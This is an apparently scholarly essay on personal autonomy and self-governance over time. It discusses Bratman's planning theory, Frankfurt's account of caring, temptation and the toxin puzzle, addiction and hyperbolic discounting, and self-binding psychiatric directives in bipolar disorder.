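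One might reply that the addict's mental life as a whole, not the craving alone, represents him. Franklin answers that Bratman gives authority to attitudes, and a whole structure is not an attitude. A better reply is that the craving does not regulate the addict's other desires the way a self-governing policy would. The addict may not even have a policy of treating the craving as a reason. This reply preserves Bratman's verdict about the addict, but it makes the argument depend largely on the regulating role, and less on ties over time than Bratman suggests.

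The satisfaction condition also helps with alienation, since it denies authority to a policy that another of the person's policies opposes. Franklin thinks it makes the theory too narrow. His character Kevin is torn over how to spend the summer. After a moment of awakening, Kevin judges that it would be best overall to devote the summer to his family, and he decides to do so because of that judgment. Franklin thinks Kevin determines this decision himself, even though he had no prior policy that he was satisfied with and that favoured the desire behind it. In Franklin's view, people can govern themselves while still dissatisfied.

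Kevin isn't being weak-willed, because he follows his judgment about what is best. Saying that he identifies with the desire by deciding to act on it doesn't help either, because theories like Bratman's explain a self-determined decision by a motive that helped cause it. Kevin would therefore have to be identified with his motive before he decides. Franklin thinks a simpler case is also possible, in which no self-governing policy moves Kevin at all, but he prefers the complicated one because some people have told him that the simpler one is impossible.

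Part of Bratman's 2017 reply develops a brief answer he had given to the philosopher R. Jay Wallace in 2014. His general method also suggests a response to Kevin's case. As Millgram emphasises, Bratman offers a model of a self-governing agent and does not say that every such agent must fit it. Other psychological structures might also amount to self-governance. If so, Kevin may govern himself in another way, and his case refutes only the claim that a satisfied policy is necessary for self-governance.

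This response is a large concession, because the argument from identity was supposed to explain why policies have authority when desires do not, and Kevin apparently needs no policy of that kind. If his judgment about what is best can give his decision authority, then authority does not always come from a role over time, and a snapshot account would fit his decision most naturally. Policies might still matter for the rest of the summer, once Kevin has decided and has to arrange July and August around his decision.

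### Caring as an alternative to policies

Perhaps a person's cares have the authority that Bratman gives to her policies. Frankfurt moved in this direction in his essay *The importance of what we care about* (1982). Rousse (2016), in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, quotes the essay's contrast between desiring and caring. Frankfurt holds that a desire has "no inherent persistence", so someone can have one for just a moment, while a person who cares about something necessarily thinks of herself as having a future.

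Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, gives the example of idly wanting to flick away a crumb. He may be willing for this desire to move him, but he would not mind if it disappeared. Caring about something means wanting it and wanting to go on wanting it, at least until one has reached the goal. A person who cares regards neglecting the desire as a lapse and is disposed to revive it when it fades. Frankfurt says that willing freely requires the self to be coherent at the time, whereas caring "implies a diachronic coherence".

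Frankfurt did not become a historical theorist. In the same lectures he rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them, and says that "what counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves". So the later Frankfurt, like Bratman, is interested in how a person's life coheres over time but not in where the person's attitudes came from.

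It is less clear whether he abandoned the snapshot view. Suppose that at noon Grete wants to finish the history of her village and wants to go on wanting that until it is done, but she loses interest overnight. His definition of caring in terms of wanting to go on wanting supports a looser reading, on which she cared about the book at noon because she had both desires then. This reading is compatible with the snapshot view. His remark about persistence supports a stricter reading, on which caring must last, so Grete did not care about the book at noon, even though she was sure that she did.

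According to Franklin, Bratman claimed in 2000 that people who fit his account are also identified with what they care about, in Frankfurt's sense. Agnieszka Jaworska accepts Bratman's strategy of explaining authority through identity over time, but she gives the authority to cares instead of policies. One of her aims is to include small children and people with Alzheimer's disease, who may lack the capacity for higher-order attitudes. A grandmother with dementia might be unable to form a policy about what to count as a reason, but she may still care about her grandson, and her attempt to comfort him when he cries seems to be her own.

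To show that cares connect a life over time, Jaworska counts two attitudes as indirectly connected if both refer in a consistent way to the same object. The grandmother's worry in the morning and her relief in the afternoon are both about the boy. Franklin objects that sharing an object does not connect the attitudes to each other. He believes that the Lakers will be the next basketball champions and also wants them to be, but neither attitude refers to the other. He seems right that a shared object is not enough. But the grandmother's relief makes sense only because she was worried, while Franklin's belief and desire need not be related in this way. Jaworska can therefore still say that the grandmother's feelings are connected over time, even though neither refers to the other.

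Kevin's care for his family does not solve the problem his case raises, because Franklin designed the case to prevent that. Kevin has no doubts about caring for his family. He is torn over whether to do so by giving them the whole summer. Someone who loves his family just as much could spend part of the summer writing philosophy.

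## What governing oneself over time requires

Kevin's decision to devote the summer to his family takes a moment, but carrying it out takes months. He could govern himself when he decides, and again on most days in July and August, without governing himself over the summer as a whole. Bratman proposes a model of this longer kind of self-governance, with four conditions:

1. The person is carrying out a planned activity that takes time, and her plan sets the period that counts.
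2. She governs herself at the relevant times within that period.
3. Her intentions at those times are connected in the way that is normal for a planned activity.
4. Her practical standpoint at those times includes the end of governing herself over time. (An end, in this sense, is roughly something that a person cares about for its own sake.)

Someone who scratches an itch on impulse has no plan, so it is unclear what governing herself over time would mean in that case. Clara has been practising the cello since January for a concert in June, and her plan sets the relevant period at about six months. Bratman thinks the period often extends beyond a plan's last step, because when people plan, they also consider how they will look back on what they did.

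The relevant times are usually short intervals, not instants. Bratman suggests looking for intervals in which the person's basic concerns and plans stay the same, she does not reconsider them, and her plan does not call for different steps at different points. For Clara, half an hour of scales might be one.

### Ulysses and the law student

Ulysses at the mast shows why governing oneself over time requires governing oneself along the way. He manages himself successfully, but the ropes prevent him from governing himself while the sirens sing, so Bratman denies that he governs himself over the voyage. Bratman compares this to ordinary planning. When Anna plans to see the dentist on Thursday, she assumes that going will still be reasonable then. Similarly, she could not govern herself all week through a plan that works only by overpowering her on Thursday.

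Some devices for keeping oneself on course, however, do not restrain the later self. In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, Ferrero (2012) discusses activities that a person pursues with a continuing sense of the whole. He accepts that habits, reminders and small tricks can keep such an activity going when her attention lapses, provided that she often enough acts because she approves of the activity at the time. He rules out heavy reliance on devices that overcome a later self's resistance. By this standard, Clara can set an alarm to remind her to practise, but she cannot have her brother lock her in the music room every Tuesday.

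Agnes Callard and Jennifer Morton raised a different difficulty for Bratman. Sometimes a failure of self-governance starts something that the person later governs well. A man might join a choir against his better judgment, because he cannot say no to a friend, and then happily organise his weeks around it for years. Bratman answers that the man's self-governance over time starts after the lapse.

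Because plans have sub-plans, a connection can hold at one level and break at another. Bratman imagines a law student who keeps her plan to earn a degree but switches from criminal law to tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs such as negligence. Her plan for the degree still connects her first year with her last. If she has learned something that gives her conclusive reason to switch, she would be stubborn to stay in criminal law and would not be governing herself. But if she could have stayed in criminal law and still governed herself at each point, the switch somewhat reduces her self-governance over the course of the degree.

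### Sartre's young man

Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who has to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. In Bratman's version, he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Suppose he makes these decisions on Monday and Thursday and learns nothing new in between. On both days he thinks the two options cannot be ranked. This differs from an exact tie, which any small advantage would break. If he learned that his mother's flat was a little warmer than he had thought, he would still be unable to rank them.

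On each day he acts on something he deeply values and does not believe to be outweighed, so Bratman counts him as governing himself both times. On a snapshot view, there is nothing to fault on either day. But on Thursday he drops Monday's plan when he could have carried it on, and Bratman calls this shuffling. He may have kept a more general plan throughout, such as a plan to give duties of loyalty their due, which would connect the two days much as the plan for a degree connects the student's years. But he could also have kept the specific plan without going against his standpoint, so by shuffling he governs himself less over the week than he might have.

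Ferrero denies that shuffling has to threaten self-governance over time. Decisions usually change the situation in which a person later reconsiders them. If the young man had rented a flat near his mother on Tuesday and given up a place on a boat to England, staying would probably have become the better option, which would give him an ordinary reason not to switch. Bratman's claim makes a difference only if the options still cannot be ranked once these effects are counted. Ferrero sees no point in insisting that a plan settles the matter when it has changed the merits of the options so little. Sticking with it only because of the effort already spent would be the sunk-cost fallacy. He grants that someone who often shuffles may waste a lot of time, which could justify a general policy of keeping to decisions. But such a policy would allow exceptions, and it does not show that anything is wrong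 with a single switch.

Sarah Paul has argued that dropping even one decision gives a person some evidence that her decisions do not determine what she does, which makes it harder for her to rely on them when she needs to. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, object that Paul's argument gives the wrong reason for following through. In their example, you decide at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch. You order it at noon because it will be delicious, which is also why you chose it, and not to preserve your capacity for making decisions.

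Wasted effort and damaged confidence are effects of shuffling, but Bratman has to show that the young man loses some self-governance on Thursday even if the switch has no bad effects.

### Acting together with oneself

One argument for this conclusion starts from the function of intentions, which is partly to settle questions in a way that keeps a person's intentions connected over time. If self-governance over time consists in intentions functioning normally over time, it must include those connections. Bratman thinks this argument is inconclusive because of a reply he credits to Ferrero. The reply is that the function of an intention may be to maintain the connections only while the person judges that the reasons strongly favour her plan, a judgment the young man never made about staying.

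Bratman therefore turns to an analogy with people who act together. Two friends painting a house together differ from two strangers who happen to be painting opposite sides of it, and Bratman's theory of shared agency explains the difference by how the friends' intentions are related. He describes five conditions for a shared intention and argues that one person's intentions at different times meet similar conditions. His example is someone who expects to be short of time at an interview this evening and decides in advance how to answer certain questions. Suppose she decides to deal briefly with a gap in her career and move on to her last job.

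| Condition | Two friends painting a house | One person preparing for an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking intentions | Each intends that they paint it partly through the intentions of both. | In the morning she intends to act through the intention she will have tonight. Tonight she intends to follow through on the morning's intention. |
| Responsiveness and fit | Each intends that they respond to each other and that their sub-plans fit together, so that one does not buy red paint and the other blue. | In the morning she intends tonight's details to fit the ones she has already worked out. Tonight she intends the same. |
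| Dependence | Each correctly believes that the two intentions depend on each other to persist. | She has her intention in the morning because she expects to keep it. Tonight she may know that she would not have it if she had not formed it in the morning. |
| Expected success | Each believes that they will paint the house if both intentions persist. | At both times she believes that she will use her strategy if her intention persists. |
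| Openness | All this is out in the open between them. | She is able to know all this about herself throughout. |

Bratman concludes that someone who carries out a plan is, metaphorically, acting "together" with herself at other times. He thinks this parallel with shared action also explains why governing ourselves over time matters to us. The young man loses this togetherness when he shuffles, even if each decision is his own.

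The analogy is only partial, because friends can influence each other, whereas what the candidate does tonight cannot affect what she thought this morning, although her expectations about tonight can. Her later intention also does not always depend on the earlier one, since she might have arrived at the same strategy during the interview anyway. For similar reasons, Bratman rejects Edward McClennen's idea of a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. The earlier self is gone when the later one acts, so she cannot respond if the later self breaks the deal. A closer social parallel is a cathedral built over several generations, because the first masons can influence the last but not the other way round.

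Nefsky and Tenenbaum think that once we accept, as Bratman does, that a person is not literally several agents, there is nothing left to explain about how someone can act on an earlier decision and still be autonomous. If you buy a burrito because you decided to at breakfast, you are acting on your own freely formed intention. They think philosophers who see a puzzle here are treating the earlier self as someone else giving orders. They also doubt that rational pressure from the past would solve such a puzzle if there were one, because people can use rational pressure to manipulate each other. For example, I might get you to do my laundry by scattering it over your floor on the day you plan to clean your house.

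This seems right about the burrito, but it does not help much with Sartre's young man. He acts on his own freely formed intention whether he stays or goes, so his being one agent cannot explain why staying would involve more self-governance. The analogy with shared agency offers an explanation, but its support is fairly weak. Painting a house together is valuable partly because the friends enjoy each other's company and can do more than either could alone. It is not obvious that one person's connected intentions have a similar value apart from what they help her achieve.

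### Three ways of dealing with temptation

In the young man's case, keeping the earlier plan is at least compatible with what he values at the time. Temptation is a harder case, because a tempted person prefers to abandon her plan when the moment comes. Pettigrew gives an example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021). At one o'clock, after a morning's work, he would like to spend five minutes on social media. He would rather not log on at all than spend thirty minutes there, but he knows that his preferences will change once he is online and change back after he logs off.

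| Time | Most preferred | In between | Least preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00, before logging on | five minutes | none | thirty minutes |
| 1:05, once online | thirty minutes | five minutes | none |
| 1:31, after logging off | five minutes | none | thirty minutes |

If he acts on his strongest preference each time, he logs on at one o'clock and stays for half an hour, which is the result he considers worst both before and after.

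"Sophisticated choice" means predicting one's later choices and taking them into account now. At one o'clock Pettigrew predicts that he would stay online, so his real options are thirty minutes and none, and he does not log on. This avoids the worst result, but it also rules out a shorter session, which he would prefer to none. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, discusses a case with the same structure, using television episodes instead of minutes online. The sophisticated viewer watches nothing, even though at every point in time she would prefer one episode to none.

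Pettigrew could also bind himself. At 12:59 he could install an app that logs him off after five minutes. If the app is not too much trouble, he gets nearly what he wants. But he notes that many theorists of autonomy think removing options reduces a person's autonomy, especially options she would have chosen. At 1:05 he would choose to stay online, but the app would stop him, as the ropes stop Ulysses. On Bratman's model, this is self-management without self-governance.

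On a third approach, "resolute choice", Pettigrew adopts the plan he likes best at one o'clock and follows it. He logs on, logs off at 1:05, and gets the five minutes he wanted, without an app. But it is hard to see why he should follow a plan he no longer prefers. Pettigrew objects that if someone had a plan for her whole life, resolute choice would require her to stick to it, so she could never rationally act on new preferences.

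David Gauthier tried to justify something like resolution by arguing that we should evaluate whole strategies for making decisions, not single actions. His original case involves two farmers whose fields ripen at different times. The farmer with the later harvest will help with the earlier one only if he can trust his neighbour to return the favour. The neighbour is therefore better off being someone who keeps assurances, even though keeping this one will take him a day's work. Similarly, at 1:05 Pettigrew prefers five minutes to none, and he would not have logged on without his resolution, so he is better off keeping it than if he had never made it.

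Thoma argues that the crucial difference between the two cases is that Pettigrew's preferences change, while the farmer's stay the same throughout, so the farmer can use them to judge which strategy is best. By Pettigrew's preferences at one o'clock, the best strategy is to resolve on five minutes and keep to it, but by his preferences at 1:05, the best strategy would have been one that gave him thirty. Thoma concludes that as long as current preferences are the standard of rationality, these arguments cannot show that resisting temptation is rational. She suggests that the standard should be something other than preferences, and that a person's preferences at the moment of temptation might then misrepresent it.

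### Wanting to govern oneself

Bratman also looks beyond the tempted person's current preference to her practical standpoint. In his main example, you resolve this morning to have only one glass of wine at tonight's party. You know that at the party you will judge it better to drink more, and that tomorrow you would regret it if you did. If you keep your resolution, you seem to act against your own judgment at the time, which is normally a failure of self-governance. If you drink more, you break with this morning's plan. Either way, you do not clearly govern yourself over time, even though most people would regard willpower as one of the best examples of doing so.

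In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) asked why a person's ranking of her options when she acts should always determine what it is rational for her to do. In 2017 he considered several ways an earlier resolution could matter. You could make a side bet that you will stop at one glass, or avoid reopening the question, as the philosopher Richard Holton recommends. These methods often work, but people also resist temptation when they have made no bet and have already reconsidered. You could also notice that your judgment at the party differs from your judgments before and after, and adjust it to match. But at the party you think those other judgments are mistaken. This method also wouldn't help Sartre's young man, whose judgment never changes.

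Bratman's solution is to add the end, or goal, of governing oneself over time. If you have this end, your standpoint at the party includes a reason to keep your resolution that is independent of the merits of wine. The end applies only when you are carrying out a plan and your standpoint, including the end itself, would support a choice that keeps your intentions connected. It is not the end of governing yourself as much as possible, which would count against taking a nap.

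That condition sounds circular, because the end supports one glass only if your standpoint does, and your standpoint may do so only because of the end. A charity donor can make a similar pledge by promising five thousand pounds on condition that her gift brings the appeal up to its target. She pays if the appeal is three thousand short, but not if it is eight thousand short. At the party, suppose that your other concerns favour drinking more by a margin of three points, and that governing yourself over time is worth five points to you. Your standpoint as a whole then favours one glass, so you can keep your resolution without acting against your standpoint, and your judgment about the wine can change to match.

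If the end is worth only two units, your standpoint still favours drinking. The end then does not apply, and you may be governing yourself at the party when you abandon your plan, though not over the whole day. Bratman accepts this result because he does not want a planner to be rigid, and people sometimes decisively reject an earlier plan. The model therefore explains how willpower can be a form of self-governance without implying that it always is. For Sartre's young man, the end counts in favour of staying, but it need not make staying the better option, because two options that cannot be ranked may still be impossible to rank after one of them improves.

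### More than tidiness?

Bratman considered and rejected simpler ends that would produce similar results. Jordan Howard Sobel suggested that a person might simply value steadfastness. But this could be no more than a taste for a tidy mind, or "psychic tidiness", the phrase Niko Kolodny used when he asked why anyone should care whether their attitudes cohere. Thomas Kelly argued that it can be sensible to want one's past efforts not to have been in vain, but someone who made a resolution only this morning has put no effort into it yet. Bratman prefers the end of self-governance over time because it involves more than coherence and is plausibly worth wanting.

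Self-governance over time consists of governing oneself at each time and having connected plans, but its extra value may come only from the first. Most people would agree that governing oneself at each time is worth wanting, but Sartre's young man already does that when he shuffles. He lacks connected plans, and a critic can say that wanting them for their own sake is just a preference for tidiness. Bratman has to reply that connected plans let a person act together with herself, so the value of self-governance over time depends heavily on the analogy with shared agency.

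Bratman infers that planners have the end of governing themselves over time, because this would explain how they can do so in the face of temptation. Millgram, in a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman's 2018 collection, finds this hard to believe as a claim about what people want. He notes that the popularity of romance novels and thrillers suggests that many people long to be swept away. People also have children, take jobs that put them at the mercy of an employer's whims, and use their phones to change their arrangements minute to minute. If Bratman means instead that people should adopt the end because it fits well with their other attitudes, Millgram thinks we should expect people to acquire many other ends in the same way, which would be a large change to Bratman's picture of practical reasoning.

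In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman compares the end of governing oneself over time to a keystone, which holds an arch together and is held in place by the arch. He does not treat this end as essential to being an agent. He also concedes that something's value does not by itself put rational pressure on anyone to pursue it, since there are too many good things for one life. The pressure is supposed to come from the role the end plays in the life of someone who can already plan and govern herself.

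Much of this dispute concerns whether abandoning plans is irrational, which is a separate question from what autonomy requires. Millgram's example of a battalion commander shows the difference. A commander who follows orders but plans badly makes the same mistake as a bad planner who runs her own life, so Millgram doubts that the second person's interest in self-governance explains the mistake. This is a serious problem for Bratman's theory of rational planning, but less so for his account of autonomy, because he could say that a commander can plan rationally without governing himself.

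Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, grants that self-governance can support rational requirements on a person's plans at one time, but doubts that the argument extends to plans over time. Shemmer (2025), in *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, argues that even at one time, self-governance does not give a person a reason to make her plans consistent on every occasion. Another danger is bootstrapping, where someone creates a reason for a foolish act merely by deciding to do it. In his replies to critics (2021), also titled *Planning, time, and self-governance*, Bratman maintains that the end of self-governance need not create such reasons where they would be unacceptable. The end's conditional form helps, because the end does not support a decision that the rest of the person's standpoint strongly opposes.

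Clara's case raises a doubt about whether autonomy itself requires having self-governance over time as an end. She might practise every Tuesday for months because she loves the cello, never tempted to stop and not caring whether she governs herself. Bratman allows the end to be implicit, but even an implicit end would play no role in her practising. It seems more plausible that people need the end only when something threatens their plans than that Clara fails to govern herself because she lacks it. Bratman could probably accept this, since he is describing a robust form of self-governance.

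### Regret and the toxin puzzle

The aim of governing oneself can also seem to support too much. In a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983, an eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Only the intention matters, and he will pay you tomorrow morning, before you have to decide whether to drink. Kavka doubted that a rational person could form the intention, since she knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink.

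Bratman asks what happens if you do form the intention to drink the toxin. By the afternoon, the money is already in your account. If you drink, you follow through on your earlier plan, and your intentions from midnight to the afternoon are connected just as they are when you stop at one glass. If you care enough about governing yourself over time, drinking the toxin might then count as self-governance, which Bratman thinks is wrong. He could say that avoiding the illness matters more to you than governing yourself over time. But he has already allowed that end to outweigh the attraction of more wine, and he sees no principled reason why it should always outweigh the wine but never the illness.

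Bratman distinguishes the cases by whether you will later regret what you did. The morning after the party, you will not regret having stopped at one glass, but you will regret having drunk the toxin. Bratman counts only regret based on what you knew when you acted, so regret at learning later that the toxin had permanently damaged your liver would not count. Someone who keeps her resolution at the party acts together with both her earlier and her later self, while someone who drinks the toxin acts together only with her earlier self. Bratman thinks the later time counts because plans usually extend to it, at least implicitly. A plan to resist temptation includes being glad afterwards that one did, and a plan to get the billionaire's money includes looking back on how one got it.

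Bratman's argument is weakest where it relies on when the plan ends. Someone could plan to get the money and drink the toxin without thinking about the evening. She would then meet the condition on connections during the period set by her plan. Bratman needs a reason, other than wanting the right verdict, to extend that period to the evening. Also, a woman who prides herself on always doing what she has decided to do might be ill all night and regret nothing. Bratman reaches his conclusion about the toxin by assuming that you would regret drinking it, so he might have to accept that this woman governs herself when she drinks it.

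In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), Hinchman also rejects Bratman's version of the condition. He offers a counterexample and rebuilds the condition around a person's trust in herself. The relevant regret is then about having trusted an earlier intention, which is narrower than regretting how things turned out.

It may be possible to distinguish the cases without appealing to regret. On the morning of the party, you already think it would be best to have one glass that night. At midnight before the toxin, you want to intend to drink it, because the intention earns the money, but you would much prefer to be paid and not drink. You never favour drinking it for its own merits or its effects. One could require that a person's earlier standpoint supported the act itself, and not merely the intention to do it. This would explain why the toxin case is different without relying on how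 the person feels later or where their plan ends, and regret would then be a sign of the difference rather than its source.

Expected regret is also of little use to people who don't expect any. Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, observes that tempted people are often confident that giving in will make them happy, and that sometimes they are right. His main objection concerns people who break a decision without ever revising it. In his example, he decides to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He answers some emails, goes out for coffee, reads a chapter of a library book, stares at his bookshelf and reformats his bibliography. Each of these seems compatible with finishing the section, and some might even help. By noon he has added a paragraph and a footnote.

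Schwenkler never decided to do something other than write, so there was no moment at which expected regret could have stopped him, or at which his end of governing himself could have favoured the plan over its rivals. His intention lasted all morning and his small choices seemed to fit it, so his plans appeared to be connected as Bratman requires. The failure must lie in his self-governance along the way. Bratman allows for this, since he grants that a person can fail to follow her standpoint during an interval without failing at any particular moment in it.

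## Whether autonomy needs unity over time

Someone could accept Bratman's description of self-governance over time and still doubt that such self-governance is part of autonomy. Connected plans might be merely useful, as a good memory is. A forgetful person gets less done, but what she does is still her own. Addiction is a good test of this doubt because it seems to reduce people's autonomy even when they choose each drink or dose themselves.

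### Addiction and the will over time

Frankfurt's unwilling addict is always overpowered by his craving. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks few real addicts are like this. Levy (2018), in *Addiction*, points out that the price of a drug affects how much addicts use, and that alcoholics still respond to price after a first drink. Most addicts eventually give up, many of them without help. Withdrawal doesn't explain much either, since people relapse months or years after their symptoms have ended. A lapse can also take hours or days of planning, for example to find the money and invent a story for the family.

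If addicts take drugs because they judge at the time that it is best, it is not obvious what they have lost. Levy (2012), in *Autonomy, responsibility and the oscillation of preference*, answers that regular and predictable reversals of preference weaken an addict's ability to impose her will on her behaviour over time. Suppose Lena resolves every morning not to drink, but judges every evening that she may as well. She acts on her own judgment each time, but she cannot carry out any plan that requires her to be sober two evenings in a row.

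Henden (2023), in *Addiction and autonomy*, traces Levy's argument to a 2006 paper, which explained the reversals partly by "hyperbolic discounting". On this model, a reward that would be worth A immediately has the value V = A/(1 + kD) after a delay D, where k measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose an evening's drinking is worth 40 to Lena, staying sober is worth 100 but its reward comes three days later, and k is 1 per day. Ten days before the evening, she prefers sobriety, which is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, to drinking, which is worth 40/11, or about 3.6. When the drink is in front of her, her preference reverses, because drinking is worth the full 40 and sobriety only 100/4, or 25.

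Steep discounting alone would not produce this result. If every day of delay halved a reward's value, sobriety would be worth 12.5 when the drink was worth 40. The ratio between the two values would have been the same ten days earlier, so Lena would have preferred drinking all along. Steepness still matters in the hyperbolic formula, because she would never switch if k were below 0.5.

The evidence on discounting partly supports Levy. A review, *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, reports a robust link between substance use disorders and steep discounting, and that people discount drug rewards hyperbolically. But the link may not hold for every drug. In *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine*, the average discount rate (k) was 0.084 for people dependent on opioids and 0.045 for healthy controls, but the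 cannabis and nicotine groups did not differ significantly from the controls. In *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder*, women with substance use disorders did not discount gains significantly more steeply than other women. A discount rate is also only indirect evidence about how often someone abandons her resolutions.

Levy later proposed a mechanism for the reversals. In experiments on monkeys, an unexpected squirt of juice caused a spike in dopamine. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or a tone came before the juice, the spike followed the signal instead. The dopamine seemed to register that things were going better than expected. Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, so the brain may keep registering an unexpected reward even in an experienced user. Levy suggests that cues associated with the drug then change an addict's view of what is worth doing.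 Lena might meet an old friend and think it would be fun to talk about the past. She doesn't judge that a drink would be best until the friend takes her to a bar they used to go to, where her view changes again.

Levy's *How Addicts Lose Control* concludes that addicts lose control over the mental states that control their behaviour, not over the behaviour itself, and that this impairs their agency over time. But if a faulty mechanism produces Lena's judgment in the bar, a defender of the snapshot view can say that she is not governing herself then. Her resolution that morning would only help us notice the fault.

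Levy admits that the mechanism may not be faulty. Some evidence suggests that drug cues cause no larger dopamine responses than other cues do. If so, an addict's changes of judgment would be the same kind of thing as ordinary weakness of will, and Lena would differ from other people mainly in how regularly she reverses her decisions. So the argument from addiction supports unity over time best if nothing is wrong with the addict's judgment at any single moment.

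### Ordinary reversals and willing addicts

Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu, who regard addictions as strong appetites for pleasure, deny that the reversals matter so much. According to Henden, they reply to Levy that people who are not addicted often reverse their preferences too, so reversals undermine autonomy only if we hold people to an ideal that few meet. This is a fair objection to treating any reversal as a loss of autonomy, but some reversals do more damage than others. Someone who breaks his diet on Fridays can still plan the rest of his life, whereas Lena's drinking may disrupt most of her life.

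Foddy and Savulescu also doubt addicts who say they want to stop, because stigma makes it hard to admit to using drugs for fun. Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013), in *Pleasure and Addiction*, drew on interviews with 69 addicted people and found that the interviewees did not avoid talking about pleasure. One said, "If I could use successfully I would." Most valued the pleasures of the drug but not an addicted life, and over time the pleasure faded while they grew more resentful of the drug's other effects. Their answers suggest that many addicts have a lasting standpoint that their drug use frustrates.

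Other addicts may have no such standpoint. Henden cites a US government report that 21.1 million people needed treatment in 2006 but were not receiving it, and that only 4.5% of them felt they needed it. He argues that drug use can give people a daily routine, company and an identity, and so become something they value for years. Levy accepts that an addict who always or usually prefers the drug is not less autonomous.

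Henden thinks this is wrong about people with severe addictions. In his view, they often use drugs to control bad feelings, which come back worse when the drug wears off, so they use more. Meanwhile, they lose interest in their families and hobbies and come to value drugs most. If these people have lost some autonomy, stable values and connected plans are not enough for autonomy. They might still be necessary, and Levy's argument requires only that. But Henden's cases are a problem for defenders of the planning view, who would have to explain what is wrong with a settled addict whose policies all support his drug use.

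### Asking in advance to be overruled

Some people with bipolar disorder can predict their reversals well enough to make legal arrangements for them. In a "self-binding directive", or Ulysses contract, a person asks for compulsory admission or treatment in a future crisis, knowing that she will probably refuse it then. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). Gergel and Owen (2015) point out in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* that people who know mania will almost certainly cause them enormous damage may prefer to let others they trust enforce treatment, even if it is traumatic.

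If such a directive protects the patient's autonomy, then autonomy seems to depend on more than what she wants at the moment. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, examined what patients themselves think. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people with bipolar disorder completed it and met the conditions for inclusion. Of these, 719 (77%) thought self-binding statements were a good idea, 120 were neutral and 90 were opposed. The researchers then analysed written reasons from 565 people, of whom 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had experience of involuntary detention. Many people gave more than one reason:

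| Reason | In favour (463 people) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 411 | 8 | 8 |
| Thinking during illness is still valid | 7 | 5 | 26 |
| Practical benefits, such as ensuring treatment | 58 | 2 | 1 |
| Benefits to autonomy, empowerment or rights | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Harm to autonomy, self-respect or rights | 1 | 7 | 26 |
| Practical harms, such as unsuitable treatment | 7 | 8 | 6 |
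| Difficulties in writing or applying a directive | 63 | 36 | 33 |

One supporter, who already gives staff permission to detain her if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." An opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and defended the right to make bad decisions. Another opponent, who found mania enjoyable and productive, feared that a psychiatrist would push to treat manic episodes as well as depressive ones. Several people worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document.

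These percentages may not hold for people with bipolar disorder in general. The response rate, including carers, was under 6%, and most of those who gave reasons were white British women. Respondents were first told that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. They were then asked only whether an advance care plan should stand if the person no longer agreed with it during an illness, with no mention of compulsory treatment.

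Supporters of directives mostly cited how their thinking changes when they are ill, and only 8% of them mentioned benefits such as autonomy or empowerment. Gergel and colleagues note that most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only when the person had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. A defender of the snapshot view can agree with these patients, because someone who cannot make the decision has little autonomy for the directive to override. The survey therefore gives little support to the stronger claim that an earlier decision can take priority over a later one when the person is fully capable of making both.

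Evidence on how well advance planning works is also hard to apply to this question. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* reports a randomised trial of 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had a previous compulsory hospitalisation. The group offered help from peer workers in preparing advance directives had significantly fewer compulsory admissions than the control group. But the trial concerned psychiatric advance directives in general, and a self-binding directive may succeed when it leads to a compulsory admission that the patient had asked for.

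### Acting on one's own earlier decision

Nefsky and Tenenbaum think there is nothing puzzling about buying a burrito because you decided at breakfast to buy one, and they extend the point to all decisions about the future. On their view, if you did something because you intended to, then in the normal case you acted autonomously, however much time passed between the decision and the act.

They defend this by finding an immediate counterpart for each feature that seems special to decisions made in advance. Suppose you decide today to spend tomorrow evening finishing a quilt for your aunt. When your cousin invites you to a karaoke bar, you refuse to reconsider because you suspect you would talk yourself into going. Refusing to reconsider need not mean letting an earlier self overrule you, because you may do the same without an earlier plan. If you dive into a cold pool after your wedding ring,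 for example, you may stop yourself from thinking about giving up. Manipulating yourself does not require a delay either. One of their characters eats leftovers from her guests' plates with her right hand while her left hand pours detergent on the food.

These examples make it doubtful that past decisions need special authority. They do not settle Lena's case, because she abandons her morning's decision instead of acting on it. In the evening she drinks because she intends to, so she seems to act autonomously unless something else is wrong. In their discussion of temptation, Nefsky and Tenenbaum say that the nearness of a pleasure can corrupt a person's judgment, which might be what goes wrong here. But this explanation, like the one based on a faulty mechanism, works only if Lena's judgment in the bar is defective.

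Nefsky and Tenenbaum also argue that autonomy always takes some time. Acting autonomously requires more than doing what you prefer, since you could do that by luck. Your judgments have to guide you, and guidance is a process. This is a good objection to the view that autonomy could exist at a single instant. But on this argument, autonomy requires unity only for as long as it takes to think and act, which may be a few seconds.

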